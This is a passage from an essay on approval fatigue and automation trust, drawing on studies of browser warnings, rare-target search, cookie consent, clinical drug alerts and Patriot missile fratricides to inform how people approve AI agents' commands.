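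The gap between the browsers is harder to explain by costs and benefits, since the errors were much the same. Part of it comes from the browsers' design. Firefox stored a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again at every visit. If someone met two sites with faulty certificates, turned back from one and visited the other nine times, Chrome would record nine click-throughs in ten warnings and Firefox one in two, for identical behaviour. Chrome also gave users no way past the warning on some important sites, where they might have been more careful. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers. The repeated warnings may also have made Chrome's users less attentive, but the data can't separate that from the effect of counting the same decision several times.

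People's responses to Chrome's certificate warnings show signs of both care and reflex. They clicked through 82 percent of warnings about an untrusted issuer but 57 percent of those about an expired certificate, so at least some people took in what the warning said. The untrusted-issuer error was also the most common, and people dismissed it fastest, with about half of the click-throughs coming within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue. They also suggest that an expired certificate surprises people because the site used to work, which fits Norman's observation that a confirmation helps when the user isn't expecting it.

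Expertise did not reliably make people more cautious. Firefox users on Linux, who tend to be more technical, clicked through 35 percent of phishing warnings, while those on Windows clicked through 9 percent. Linux offers no extra protection against a fake login page, but these users may have been curious, or confident they could look at a dangerous site without being fooled.

Google then redesigned Chrome's certificate warning, using visual cues to steer people towards the safe choice. In a field experiment, the new design raised the share of people who turned back by nearly 30 percentage points. After Google released it in Chrome 37 in 2014, the share among ordinary users rose from 37 to 62 percent. A new layout doesn't make an attack more likely or more harmful, so people must judge the risk partly by how a warning looks. But the increase doesn't show that they read the warning more carefully,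 because a person can follow a visual cue to the safe button without reading the text. That may be good enough for a browser, where turning back is usually a minor inconvenience, but an AI agent couldn't do its work if its approver always followed a cue to refuse.

### People miss what they seldom find

Even someone who decides to read every prompt may miss a harmful one, because people overlook more targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School and his colleagues showed this in 2005 by asking volunteers to search for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. Each picture stayed on the screen until the volunteer answered, so nobody missed a target by looking away at the wrong moment. Volunteers missed 7 percent of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025),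 in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Some of those misses may occur because a volunteer who has seen dozens of pictures without a target presses "absent" a moment before realising that the target is there. People do catch such mistakes when they can correct their last answer. This explanation is much less plausible for a radiologist, who has to write a report on each case.

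Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, spent nine months slipping 100 old mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, into the normal caseload of a hospital practice with 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3 percent to 1 percent. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported spotting an inserted case. They missed 30 percent of the cancers. Nine months later, six of them read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12 percent. All six found seven of the fifteen cancers that the practice had missed.

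The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and had no other duties, which might have helped. Evans and colleagues reply that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed to be real. That is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out interruptions or a heavy workload as causes. The evidence that rarity is the cause comes partly from the match with the laboratory results, where the researchers could change only the share of targets. Wolfe's 2016 review, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, adds similar findings for newly trained airport screeners and for specialists who read cervical smears. It suggests that rarity may cause perhaps half of the errors in cancer screening.

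Wolfe and a colleague proposed that when targets are rare, people give up searching sooner and demand stronger evidence before they say a target is present. Their ability to tell a target from clutter stays about the same. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that false alarms usually fall along with correct detections, as expected if people have become more reluctant to report a target.

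That reluctance is not foolish. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of such decisions, gives the best rule for an observer who wants to minimise the total cost of errors. The observer should report a target only when the evidence favours its presence by a ratio of more than

((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 1 when half the pictures contain a target and 99 when one in a hundred does. Even an ideal observer would therefore miss more targets when they are rare. To bring the threshold back to 1, a miss would have to be 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If one request in a thousand were harmful, a miss would have to be 999 times as bad. Evans and colleagues think this reluctance to report rare events serves people well in most of life but may not in cancer screening, where a missed tumour is far worse than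 an unnecessary follow-up.

If people were applying this rule, higher stakes should improve detection, and to some extent they do. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, paying people more for finding the rare targets reduced the effect. Kunar and colleagues asked students without medical training to look for cancers in mammograms, 4 percent of which contained one. Students missed fewer cancers after the researchers stressed the task's medical importance. In another experiment, the researchers falsely told some students that they were missing about 40 percent of cancers while most people missed 20 percent. Those students then missed fewer, but they also raised more false alarms and got no better at telling the two kinds of image apart. They had become more willing to say "cancer", which for an approver would mean refusing more harmless requests.

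Very rare targets are much harder to catch. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, even though they were finding other illegal items throughout. By analogy, an approver who reliably stops familiar dangerous commands could still miss an unfamiliar one.

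The break-even rule treats p and d as independent. If rarity lowers detection, d falls along with p, and both declines reduce the value of reading. With a detection rate of 27 percent instead of the assumed 50, reading the prompt with $1,000 at stake is worth $0.27, less than the $0.33 it costs, and the break-even harm rises from about $670 to over $1,200. The 27 percent figure from the game is only a stand-in, because a prompt shows its command in one place and the approver doesn't have to search for it. But the approver still has to decide how long to look at the command and how suspicious it must seem before refusing, and both kinds of decision shifted when Wolfe's volunteers seldom found anything.

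## What do consent pop-ups and hospital alerts show about asking too often?

Website operators and hospitals have shown approval prompts to far more people than any laboratory could recruit. Websites ask visitors to accept licence terms, privacy policies and tracking. Prescribing software interrupts doctors to warn that a drug may harm the patient.

Licence agreements were most people's first long practice at clicking "I agree". The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019), a review for the British government, describes a study that recorded the browsing of American households in 2007. In 131,729 visits to software sellers' websites, people opened the licence agreement 63 times. Many of those visitors bought nothing and so had nothing to agree to, but even among shoppers, only one or two in a thousand looked. *Personal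 Data and Privacy* (Arnold, Hillebrand and Waldburger, 2015) summarises an earlier version of the study, which found that those who did look spent 48 seconds on average.

Herley's argument about time and effort explains much of this. By one estimate in the British review, reading every privacy policy a person encounters would take about 200 hours a year. In an experiment with mock websites, 9.4 percent of people opened the terms and conditions. Adding a message that reading them would take less than five minutes raised this to 19.8 percent. People who clicked purely from habit would not have responded to the message, so at least some were weighing the time, although four in five still agreed without looking.

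### A request that looked like a licence agreement

In 2008 Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell tested whether this practice had trained people to say yes. The operators of AN.ON, a free service for anonymous web browsing, wanted users' permission to measure how secure the service was against a new kind of threat. Between May and July, a compulsory software update interrupted each user's browsing at a random moment and displayed the request.

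*Trained to accept?* (2010) describes the experiment, which covered about 80,000 users. Each saw one of twelve versions of the dialog, chosen at random. Some versions made the request politely, and some labelled the buttons to show that taking part was voluntary. Others looked more like the licence agreement shown when someone installs a program. Böhme and Köpsell recorded whether users agreed, how long they took and whether they opened the online help.

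Böhme and Köpsell found that polite wording and voluntary-sounding buttons made people less likely to agree to a consent pop-up, and that users accepted it more readily the more it resembled a licence agreement. Social psychologists had usually found that asking politely helps. Böhme and Köpsell concluded that politeness probably did help a little, but that years of licence agreements had a stronger effect, by accustoming people to dialogs that interrupt them and can't sensibly be refused. They used response times and visits to the help pages to distinguish considered answers from automatic ones.

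The finding matches the experiment with pictures of Batman, in which people agreed to share their location more often after dismissing similar-looking notices. The AN.ON users were in a more natural setting and used the service because they cared about privacy. Arnold and colleagues report that Böhme and Köpsell therefore treated their results as a best case, since ordinary users would presumably take even less care. This argument is only partly convincing, because people who depend on an anonymity service also have a good reason to help its operators test it, so a high rate of agreement among them may not reflect carelessness. Random assignment still protects the comparison between versions, because users who wanted to help were equally likely to see any of them.

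The experiment could not establish how the resemblance worked. Nobody had counted how many licence agreements each user had clicked through, so it is an inference that those agreements had trained users to accept. A dialog that looks like a licence agreement also implies that the program won't work if the user refuses, and a user who read it and drew that conclusion would agree deliberately. Both explanations depend on what people have learned from earlier dialogs, but they suggest different fixes. A new design might help people who have stopped reading, while people who think they have no choice need to learn that they can refuse.

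### The layout decides the answer

In the European Union, a website needs a visitor's consent before it stores tracking cookies, small files that let advertisers follow people from site to site. For *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Utz and colleagues showed 82,890 visitors to a German online shop different cookie notices over four months. They varied features such as the notice's position, the number of choices and whether any boxes were already ticked. When nothing was ticked in advance, fewer than one visitor in a thousand allowed every use of their data.

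Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) also randomised cookie banners in a field experiment and found that people accepted all cookies more than half the time when the design did not push them either way. The two studies covered different people, websites and years, but differences in privacy preferences can hardly explain a gap that large. Accepting everything takes one click with an "accept all" button but several with a list of empty boxes, and few people will make the extra clicks to allow tracking.

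In the later experiment, the number of clicks mattered much more than the colour of the buttons. Hiding the "reject all" button behind another click lowered the probability of rejection by about 17 percent on websites that participants visited for the researchers' surveys, and by 9 percent in their ordinary browsing. Greying out the alternatives to "accept all" changed acceptance by less than 2 percent.

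An older experiment that the Behavioural Insights Team cites shows the same thing with a single tick box. Researchers asked people who had just completed a survey whether they wanted to hear about more health surveys. Of those who had to tick the box to say yes, 48 percent agreed, compared with 74 percent of those who had to untick it to say no. At least a quarter of the sign-ups in the second group therefore came from the default rather than a wish for more surveys.

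Acceptance can be so common that a manipulative design cannot raise it much further. In the first experiment of *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, which Graßl and colleagues first published in 2021, most participants agreed to every request, seemingly by default. The researchers suggest that daily experience with real banners may have outweighed the effect of their designs. To their surprise, they also found that participants felt more in control of their data when the design made refusing harder. If that finding holds, people's reported sense of control is a poor measure of their actual control.

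The company that runs the website records each of these clicks as consent, and the law may treat it as a valid agreement even though the visitor knows nothing about the terms. Kar and Yu (2025) object to this treatment of privacy policies in *The Contractual Death and Rebirth of Privacy*. They propose that courts enforce only the parts of the text that both sides could be said to share an understanding of, and treat the rest as unenforceable boilerplate. Clicking "I agree" would still create a contract, but with fewer terms than the company wrote.

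Cookie banners are also a worse guide to approval prompts because a visitor often has no wrong answer to give, whereas approving a command that deletes a customer's only data is a mistake however the prompt is laid out. Someone who accepts all cookies may not mind being tracked, or may want to support a newspaper they like. Most participants in the 2025 experiment gave different answers on different websites, and those who did were more likely to accept on sites they knew, which suggests that their choices partly reflected real preferences. Without a correct answer, researchers can't measure a detection rate. They can show that a trivial change to the layout reverses many people's choices, which is good evidence that those people had not thought about them, but they can't say which of the two choices was the mistake.

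### Europe's plan to ask less often

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rules to reduce "consent fatigue" as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Websites would have to let visitors refuse with a single click. A site could not ask again for the same purpose for at least six months after a refusal, or while an earlier consent remained valid. Some low-risk uses, such as a site counting its own visitors, would no longer need consent. Eventually, browsers would pass on each person's choice automatically, and most websites would have to respect it, with an exception for media companies. The European Parliament and the member states' governments had to approve the proposal before it could become law.

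The one-click refusal and the six-month rule address the layout of consent pop-ups and how often they appear, respectively. Site operators who want consent currently have an incentive to keep asking, because they can treat a visitor who refuses nine times and accepts on the tenth as having agreed.

The browser setting goes further by replacing hundreds of careless answers with one given in advance, much as a developer can approve a whole class of an AI agent's commands at once. One answer is easier to think about than hundreds, but it can't reflect the differences between sites that people seem to care about. The setting's default would also matter a great deal. Farronato and colleagues found that many users dismiss banners without choosing anything and are often confused about what happens to their data when they do. If people ignored the browser's question in the same way, whoever set the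 default would in effect be answering for them.

### Why doctors override almost every drug alert

When a doctor orders a drug that may interact with one the patient already takes, prescribing software shows an alert, and the doctor can either change the order or override the alert. An override is a form of sign-off, because the prescription goes ahead after a person has dismissed the warning. Overriding is the automatic response in a clinic, much like clicking "accept" on a website's consent pop-up, and both let people get back to what they were doing.

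In published studies, clinicians override between 49 and 96 percent of alerts, according to *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017). The paper's own data cover 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York from January 2010 to June 2013. In a typical year, each received more than 4,000 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and about 1,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician acted on 19 percent of the reminders, and clinicians accepted fewer than 1 percent of the drug alerts.

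Ancker and colleagues wanted to know whether alert fatigue came from overload or desensitisation, which is similar to habituation. If clinicians were overloaded, acceptance should be lower among those who received more alerts, had more complicated patients or saw more uninformative alerts. If they were becoming desensitised, their response to a new alert should worsen over the months after it was introduced.

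The evidence favoured overload. Clinicians were about 30 percent less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional one they received per visit. About a quarter of reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient within the year, and acceptance was 10 percent lower for each rise of five percentage points in that share. The number of patients a clinician saw in a year made no difference, which counts against simple tiredness, although a yearly total is a crude measure of how tired someone is on a given day.

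Limited time, rather than inattention, could explain nearly all of the 30 percent figure. Clinicians may have read every reminder but had time for only so many vaccinations and tests per visit. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. If clinicians act on the same number however many appear, someone who receives 4.2 would accept a 24 percent smaller share than someone who receives 3.2. That falls within the study's margin of error, 18 to 40 percent, so the study can't distinguish a time limit from a real loss of attention.

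Other studies in the paper's review disagree about whether the number of alerts matters. An influential survey of the research found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode. But when expert reviewers checked patients' charts for clinically wrong overrides, the only factor they could link to these errors was the number of unimportant alerts that had arrived at the same time. The second result is more useful for designing approval prompts because it concerns the quality of decisions.

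Removing pointless alerts can also improve the response rate without making anyone read alerts more carefully. At one children's hospital, pharmacists overrode 93 percent of alerts before the hospital retired the irrelevant ones and 86 percent afterwards. If half the original alerts were irrelevant and the pharmacists had overridden all of them, removing those alerts would explain the entire drop. Of every 100 alerts, 50 would remain, and the same 7 acceptances would make up 14 percent of them. The pharmacists would still save time because they would have half as many alerts to handle.

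Ancker and colleagues found almost no sign of desensitisation when they tracked six new reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, which recommended flu vaccinations, and late in the season many patients had probably already had one. This seems to contradict the three-week app experiment, where refusals of risky apps fell steadily. However, six reminders is a small sample, and clinicians who already saw thousands of alerts a year may have had little attention left to lose. If habituation spreads between prompts that look alike, a new reminder in the old format would be familiar from its first day. In another study, the response rate to a new alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 percent to 35 percent over 36 weeks.

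None of these rates measures how many overrides were mistakes. Doctors often have information that the software lacks, such as that a patient has taken the same two drugs together for years without trouble. When clinicians overrode a drug alert and it came back for the same patient, they overrode it again 99.9 percent of the time. That could be a reflex, or a decision they had already made and saw no reason to revisit. Nurse practitioners accepted drug alerts about four times as often as doctors did, though still less than 1 percent of the time. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners follow guidelines more closely or have less training in pharmacology. If the difference comes from training, some of the doctors' overrides reflect expertise.

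### Thirty-nine pills

Clinicians can therefore override 99 percent of alerts and still practice good medicine, until they override one that matters. One such alert appeared in July 2013 at the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco. Robert Wachter, a senior physician at the university, reconstructed the case in his book *The Digital Doctor*.

Pablo Garcia, a 16-year-old with a rare genetic disease, was in hospital for a routine colonoscopy, according to HealthLeaders' *How medical tech gave a patient a massive overdose* (2015). That evening he was due to take one pill of Septra, a common antibiotic, but he received about 39.

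The error began after a pharmacist correctly noticed that the doctor's order needed fixing and asked her to re-enter it as 160 milligrams. *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT*, a review of the book, explains that the software kept whichever unit the doctor had used last, which was milligrams per kilogram of body weight. She typed 160, meaning the total dose, and the program recorded 160 milligrams for every kilogram the boy weighed. Since one pill contained 160 milligrams, the order came to one pill per kilogram, or 38.5 pills.

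By Wachter's account, the software warned the doctor and then the pharmacist of an overdose, and both dismissed the alert. *The Overdose* (2015), a post on the website MetaFilter, quotes the reason given in the series of articles drawn from the book, which is that alerts are so common that doctors and pharmacists "learn to ignore them". These two dismissals fit approval fatigue better than any other part of the story. The pharmacist had just been careful enough to send an order back, so general carelessness is an unlikely explanation. He and the doctor also had a particular reason to trust this order, because they had just corrected it.

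A robot then packaged the pills. A pharmacy worker counting out 39 pills for a single dose would very likely have asked why, but the robot's only task was to fill the order.

The nurse was the last person who could have stopped the overdose, and she was covering a ward she didn't normally work on. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that the dose seemed large to her, and that she considered checking with the head nurse but didn't because the head nurse was busy. Instead, she scanned the barcode on the first pill, and the system confirmed that the dose was 39 pills. She wondered whether the boy was part of a research project, and gave him the pills. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he eventually recovered.

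Habituation can't explain what happened at the bedside, because the nurse had read the order, doubted it and could have described exactly what was wrong. A busy superior and a machine that confirmed the order overcame her doubt, so pressure and automation bias are closer explanations. More varied or less frequent alerts might have helped the doctor and the pharmacist, but not her. She needed an easy way to get a second opinion, or software that blocked such a dose outright instead of requesting confirmation.

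The barcode scan was worse than no check at all because it confirmed only that the pill matched the order, when she wanted to know whether the order was right for the patient. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, attributes the failure to the electronic record, which gave everyone involved the same wrong dose to follow.

An extra approval adds protection only if the approver checks something other than the previous approval. Three independent checks that each catch 80 percent of wrong doses would together miss fewer than 1 percent. If the second and third checks only confirm that the dose matches the record, they catch none of the errors already in the record, and 20 percent of those errors get through.

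## Do people who confirm weapon releases face the same problem?

Like a nurse using a barcode scanner, a soldier who approves a missile launch can often check the machine only against its own record. The soldier also has less time than the nurse, and refusing may be as dangerous as approving. The best-documented cases involve the US Army's Patriot system, which shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

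### From a radar track to a launch

Patriot's radar detects an object and follows it as a "track". Software classifies the track by its location, speed, flight path and electronic emissions, and by whether it answers an Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) signal, a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. Two operators in a van see the result as a symbol on a screen. Their job is to add information the computer doesn't have, such as where friendly aircraft are flying, and to apply the rules for when they may fire. A battalion headquarters coordinates several of these crews, and the Air Force has authority over the battalion.

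Whether Patriot needs an operator's approval to fire depends on its operating mode, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on the system in the late 1970s. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only after an operator authorises it (approval by consent). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (approval by exception). Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

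Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is more likely, so the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage every step, and crews switched it on against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. By 2002 it was the default in official guidance, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024).

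A launch decision differs from a prompt on a laptop in several ways, which do not all push attention in the same direction:

| Difference | Likely effect on attention | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Raises it | A wrong approval can kill, and people search harder for rare targets when more depends on finding them |
| An attacking enemy | Raises alertness but reduces checking | The crew may die if they hesitate, and they have little time to look for contrary evidence |
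| Training | Could do either | Practice with false alarms teaches crews to question the screen, while drills in which every threat is real teach them to fire |
| Rank | Lowers it | A subordinate may defer to an order, as the first officer did at Tenerife |
| Secrecy | Lowers it | Crews who never hear about earlier errors can't adjust their trust |

The biggest difference is that a weapon crew faces an enemy. A developer who refuses a harmless command loses a few seconds, but a crew that refuses to fire at a real missile may be killed by it. Herley's cost-benefit argument therefore has to include the danger of a wrong "no" as well as the time that careful reading takes. Approving is easy for a developer, and to a crew under attack it can also seem safe.

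### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, two British Tornados were returning to an air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, was flying directly at the crew. The operators sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. They fired, and their missile killed both men in the second Tornado, which had just begun its descent.

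The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, reports that nearly every source of information that could have corrected the symbol marking the Tornado as a missile had failed. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, which the cockpit instruments may not have shown. The Patriot crew could send the encrypted IFF query but had not loaded the codes for a simpler one that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

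That left the operators with four options. They could query the aircraft again, but without the second set of codes they could only repeat the query it had not answered. They could ask headquarters, through the relay, whether any friendly aircraft were nearby. They could wait, in which case, the inquiry concluded, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Or they could fire. Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, but if the missile had been real, the operators might have been killed. They had also been trained to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

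Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The British inquiry put it at about one minute. FlightGlobal reported less than a minute and added that the crew was following up to 50 tracks. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives under ten seconds. These figures may cover different stages, such as the whole approach and the final decision. A crew could make a short radio call in a minute but would barely have time to read the screen in ten seconds. The British figure seems more reliable for this incident because the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from witnesses on both sides.

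It is also uncertain whether the crew had to approve the launch or only failed to veto it. The British summary describes operators who decided to fire. Kahn and colleagues likewise write that in at least one of the Patriot incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong track. That was probably the Tornado incident, since Hawley writes that the system was in automatic mode during the later one. The American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

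### The F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Units kept Patriot in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the system couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". This turned approval by exception, in which the system fires unless someone stops it, into a kind of approval by consent. But people gave that consent with a switch whose label suggested they were only preparing to fire.

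On 2 April, by Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters wanted only to prepare, and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired at once. The interceptor used its own seeker to search for the ballistic missile but found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

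If Hawley is right, the responsible officer signed off without deciding to fire, and fatigue played no part. The log would show his order followed by a launch, but he either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure.

US Central Command described the incident differently. According to its summary, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and the command centre each mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. As their reports matched, the operators became "increasingly confident" that the threat was real, and the centre ordered the launch. The two accounts partly agree, since matching reports would explain why the officer wanted the launchers ready, but they differ on whether anyone intended to fire.

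Neither account gives much reason to rely on the agreement between crews. If interference or a shared software weakness misled both batteries, the second report added little evidence to the first.

The officer could have left the launchers on standby, taken the batteries out of automatic mode first, or had the missile aborted after launch. An Army board recommended a reprimand, concluding that he had enough evidence to abort. Hawley calls that conclusion hindsight and thinks a reprimand was unwarranted. Central Command's spokeswoman said in December 2004 that the command had decided against disciplinary action.

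### Habit, trust, training or time?

Habituation to launch requests can't explain much of this. The Army deployed up to 40 Patriot units, but American units fired at only eleven targets in the whole campaign, nine of them real missiles, so most crews never faced a launch decision. The battery that shot down the Tornado had engaged a real Iraqi missile the day before, which might have increased the crew's confidence, but one success is far fewer than the seventy warnings that habituated the students in the app-store experiment.

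Repetition in training is a more plausible cause. An Army board, quoted by Hawley, criticised the crews' preparation as "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment". The British inquiry found that training had focused on recognising generic threats, not on spotting false alarms. A crew that practises firing whenever a symbol appears can form the habit before it sees combat, just as the drills in Hawaii gave staff practice in confirming a real alert.

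The rarity of enemy missiles also made Patriot's low error rate misleading. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, compared the nine missiles with some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. Two mistaken launches in 41,000 flights is an error rate of about one in 20,000, but with so few real targets, those two mistakes made up 18 percent of all launches. An operator could correctly believe that Patriot almost never mistook an aircraft for a missile and still be wrong to trust every missile identification it made.

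Volunteers who searched X-ray images for tools became reluctant to report one when tools were rare. The Patriot crews made the opposite error and fired too readily. The difference makes sense because the Patriot system had already reported a target, and the crews had more to fear from a missile than the volunteers did from a missed tool.

There is plenty of evidence of misplaced trust. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's team to investigate what he called an "absolute trust in automation". Hawley traces this trust partly to the 1991 war, after which the Army regarded Patriot as a triumph. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operators' training did not cover this. Nor did the nine successes in 2003 justify trusting the symbol that appeared before the Tornado incident, because all nine were against ballistic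 missiles and the Tornado was the only supposed anti-radiation missile among the eleven targets.

Still, it is hard to show that the crew that fired on the Tornado had automation bias. They did check, and the missing IFF reply was consistent with the computer's recommendation. Someone who saw the same radar track and got no IFF reply might have fired even without that recommendation. The bias is easier to see in the institution, which told crews to trust the software and gave them few ways to contradict it.

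Lack of time made the other problems worse but can't be the whole explanation, since the same minute would have been enough to hold fire. The evidence on the Tornado shootdown best fits inadequate training, which taught Army crews to act fast and to trust Patriot, so training and trust overlap as causes. In the F/A-18 shootdown, a confusing control was at least as important as training.

Later testing supports the emphasis on training, though not conclusively. According to Hawley, when the Army tested new Patriot software meant to correct the failures of 2003, crews again shot down friendly aircraft far too often in the exercise. Army evaluators concluded that the upgraded system required more skill than the current training standard provided. The crews weren't under attack, so fear for their lives can't explain the errors.

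The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, but Hawley is less hopeful. Vane had described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect people to watch an automated system reliably for that long. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice, whichever mode it is in. After a Patriot unit shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. They fired nothing more in that campaign, but Iraq also fired no more ballistic missiles at them, so it is unknown whether the rule would have made them miss real threats.

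The Navy's experience suggests that giving people the decision doesn't guarantee a good one. Its Aegis system has much the same automatic functions as Patriot, but Kahn and colleagues describe a culture that prefers human judgement, in which several trained sailors help identify each track. In 1988 the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military one. They disbelieved or misread the system, so being more sceptical of it would not have saved the airliner. A similar mistake happened in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F and almost hit another, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*.

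### Does the interface make it easier to say yes?

Mary Cummings, an engineer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, blames part of the Vincennes disaster on the display. It didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so sailors had to work that out in the middle of a battle by comparing altitude readings taken at different times. Cummings also worked on a control interface for the Navy's Tomahawk missile. Tests of an early design showed that more automation did not necessarily make the people who redirected missiles perform better.

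In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings argues that an interface can act as a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from the harm they do. Someone who directs a missile with a mouse from a thousand miles away sees none of its effects. If a computer also recommended the target, the operator can feel that the computer made the decision. Cummings gives the example of a real missile-planning program, built on Microsoft Excel, whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog. She thinks such a decoration could make planning people's deaths feel more like a game.

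She draws partly on Stanley Milgram's 1960s experiments, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. By her account, 70 percent refused when they could see the victim, but only 35 percent did when the victim was out of sight. She also cites interviews in which 29 computer science students held computers at least partly responsible for errors.

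The argument is plausible, but it isn't based on an experiment with weapon controls. Milgram's volunteers were obeying a human authority, and people can approve a strike carelessly without feeling detached from killing. The moral buffer also fits the Patriot case poorly, because the crew that fired at the Tornado believed it was a missile coming for them. It applies better to planned strikes approved from a safe distance, like those in reports from Gaza and Iran.

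Cummings's account includes one route to approval fatigue. She describes a hospital program that estimates when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant staff only to consult it, but if it keeps being right, busy staff may begin to adopt its answer by default. An officer who approves targets could begin to accept a system's recommendations in the same way. A moral buffer, by contrast, could affect the officer from the first approval.

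Cummings's proposed remedy, holding people accountable, has better evidence. In one flight-simulator experiment she cites, participants who had to justify their performance followed fewer wrong recommendations and missed fewer problems that the automation hadn't flagged. She also suggests involving as few people as possible in each decision, because individuals in a group tend to feel less responsible. That conflicts with the common instinct to add another approver, and with the Navy's practice of having several sailors identify each track. Whether extra people are worth adding probably depends on whether they have information of their own.

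### Experiments on machine advice about force

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how easily a machine could change people's minds. In their first experiment, 135 people played a drone-warfare simulation after a reminder that mistakes could kill children. In each of twelve rounds, they saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random, but it told participants only that it could be wrong.

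When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58 percent of the time and their decision about whether to kill 62 percent of the time. When it agreed, they almost never changed their minds. Their first answers were right in 72 percent of rounds, but accuracy fell to 54 percent after the robot disagreed. The results were no different when the robot was on a screen instead of in the room.

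Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, which is a fair description given that the robot was guessing. But participants never learned whether any answer was correct, so they couldn't discover that the robot was useless. If they assumed it was about as accurate as they were, each side would have seemed equally likely to be right when they disagreed, and switching would have seemed harmless. They were also more likely to switch when their first answer had been wrong, which kept their accuracy above the roughly 46 percent that would have resulted from reversing 58 percent of answers at random. And they were more reluctant to abandon a judgement that the target was civilian. The experiment is strong evidence that people will trust a machine without any evidence that it is reliable, but weaker evidence that they will ignore clear signs that it is wrong.

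Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) studied a much larger group, about 9,000 adults in nine countries, who received advice on a national-security identification task. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If the same is true of soldiers, a short course on a new system could leave them more trusting than no course, which would fit the criticism of Patriot's training.

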